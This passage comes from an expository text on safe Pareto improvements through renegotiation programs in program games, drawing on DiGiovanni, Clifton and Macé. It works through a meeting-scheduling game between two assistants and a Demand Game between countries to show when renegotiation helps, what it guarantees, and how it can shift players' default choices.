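2. Otherwise, it computes the outcome that the two default programs would reach against each other.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If the two functions give the same result, it plays its part in the new outcome. If they differ, it plays its part in the default outcome.

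In the earlier example of two assistants arranging a meeting, both renegotiation functions might turn every failure to meet into a meeting at the third slot, which raises each owner's payoff from 0 to 1. When the players add the same renegotiation function to whatever default programs they have, the result is an SPI by construction.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé then ask whether a player would want to submit such a program, given her own beliefs about the other's program. They assume, as before, that she expects no punishment for renegotiating: without an agreement, the other program treats hers like her default. A matching condition applies to her default program. There are then three cases:

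- If the other program cannot renegotiate, hers runs its default and gets the default's response, so nothing changes.
- If both can renegotiate but their functions disagree, both play the default outcome, and again nothing changes.
- If the functions agree, she gets at least as much as she would have got by default.

Adding a renegotiation function therefore never lowers her expected payoff, but it raises her payoff only if she thinks there is some chance of an agreement that improves her own result. So the argument also requires that she favor renegotiation when she is otherwise indifferent.

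### Agreeing on an improvement

If two programs have different renegotiation functions, they fall back on the default, so the players could fail to coordinate on an improvement just as they failed to coordinate in the original game. To reduce this risk, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé let each program offer a set of acceptable improvements that can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome in the overlap that no other outcome there improves on.

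This guarantees each player at least her lowest payoff across the game's Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the meeting game, Player 1's favorite slot gives the players 3 and 1, and Player 2's gives them 1 and 3, so each is guaranteed at least 1. If the programs would otherwise fail to agree, Player 1 adds the outcomes that give Player 2 exactly 1 and herself at least 1. Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed. The two additions overlap at the third slot, where each gets 1.

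Player 1 loses nothing against a program that would have accepted her favorite slot. Her program detects that the default agreement is already 3 and 1, so it adds nothing worse for her. If her offer could not depend on the other program, she might add the third slot when it was not needed, and the rule might then select it over a better outcome.

The argument requires each player to be certain that the other program will not respond by withdrawing offers it would otherwise have made. The guarantee can also be very weak. In the Demand Game, an outcome in which only one country has an army gives one country 5 and the other −5. This is Pareto-optimal because no outcome gives anyone more than 5. The guaranteed minimum is therefore −5, which is worse than war. If the countries could first exclude those outcomes, the minimum would rise to 0, and the guarantee would rule out war.

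### Defaults that respond to the remapping

A renegotiation program improves on the default program it contains. But the possibility of renegotiating can affect which default program a player chooses. Suppose Player 2 in the meeting game thinks there is a 10% chance that Player 1 will go to his favorite slot and a 90% chance that she will go to her own. Without renegotiation, his expected payoff is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from going to his slot and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from going to hers. So he goes to hers, and if she goes there too, she gets 3.

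Now suppose both players know that a failure to meet will lead to the third slot. Insisting gives Player 2 an expected payoff of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, while going to Player 1's slot gives him 1 for certain. So he insists, the programs renegotiate, and Player 1 gets 1 instead of 3. Renegotiation improves on the outcome the submitted programs would otherwise have produced, but Player 1 would have done better if it had never been available.

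An owner may choose a different program because of the commitment. Neither the construction of the programs nor the assumption against punishment, which only concerns how a given program responds to renegotiation, rules this out. To conclude that players do at least as well as they would have done without the commitment, we need to assume that their defaults would have been the same. This assumption replaces the isomorphism assumption of the original version, which requires representatives to play two games in matching ways. It requires them to make one decision as if nobody were going to soften its consequences.

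The players can secure this by fixing their defaults before anyone thinks of remapping them. For example, each country could seal its orders in an envelope, and the two could then agree on what to do if the orders would lead to war. But countries that expect such an agreement will seal bolder orders. They could instead appoint representatives to write the orders and instruct them to treat war as a real danger. The representatives would then have to pursue payoffs they know are partly fictitious, as they do under delegation.
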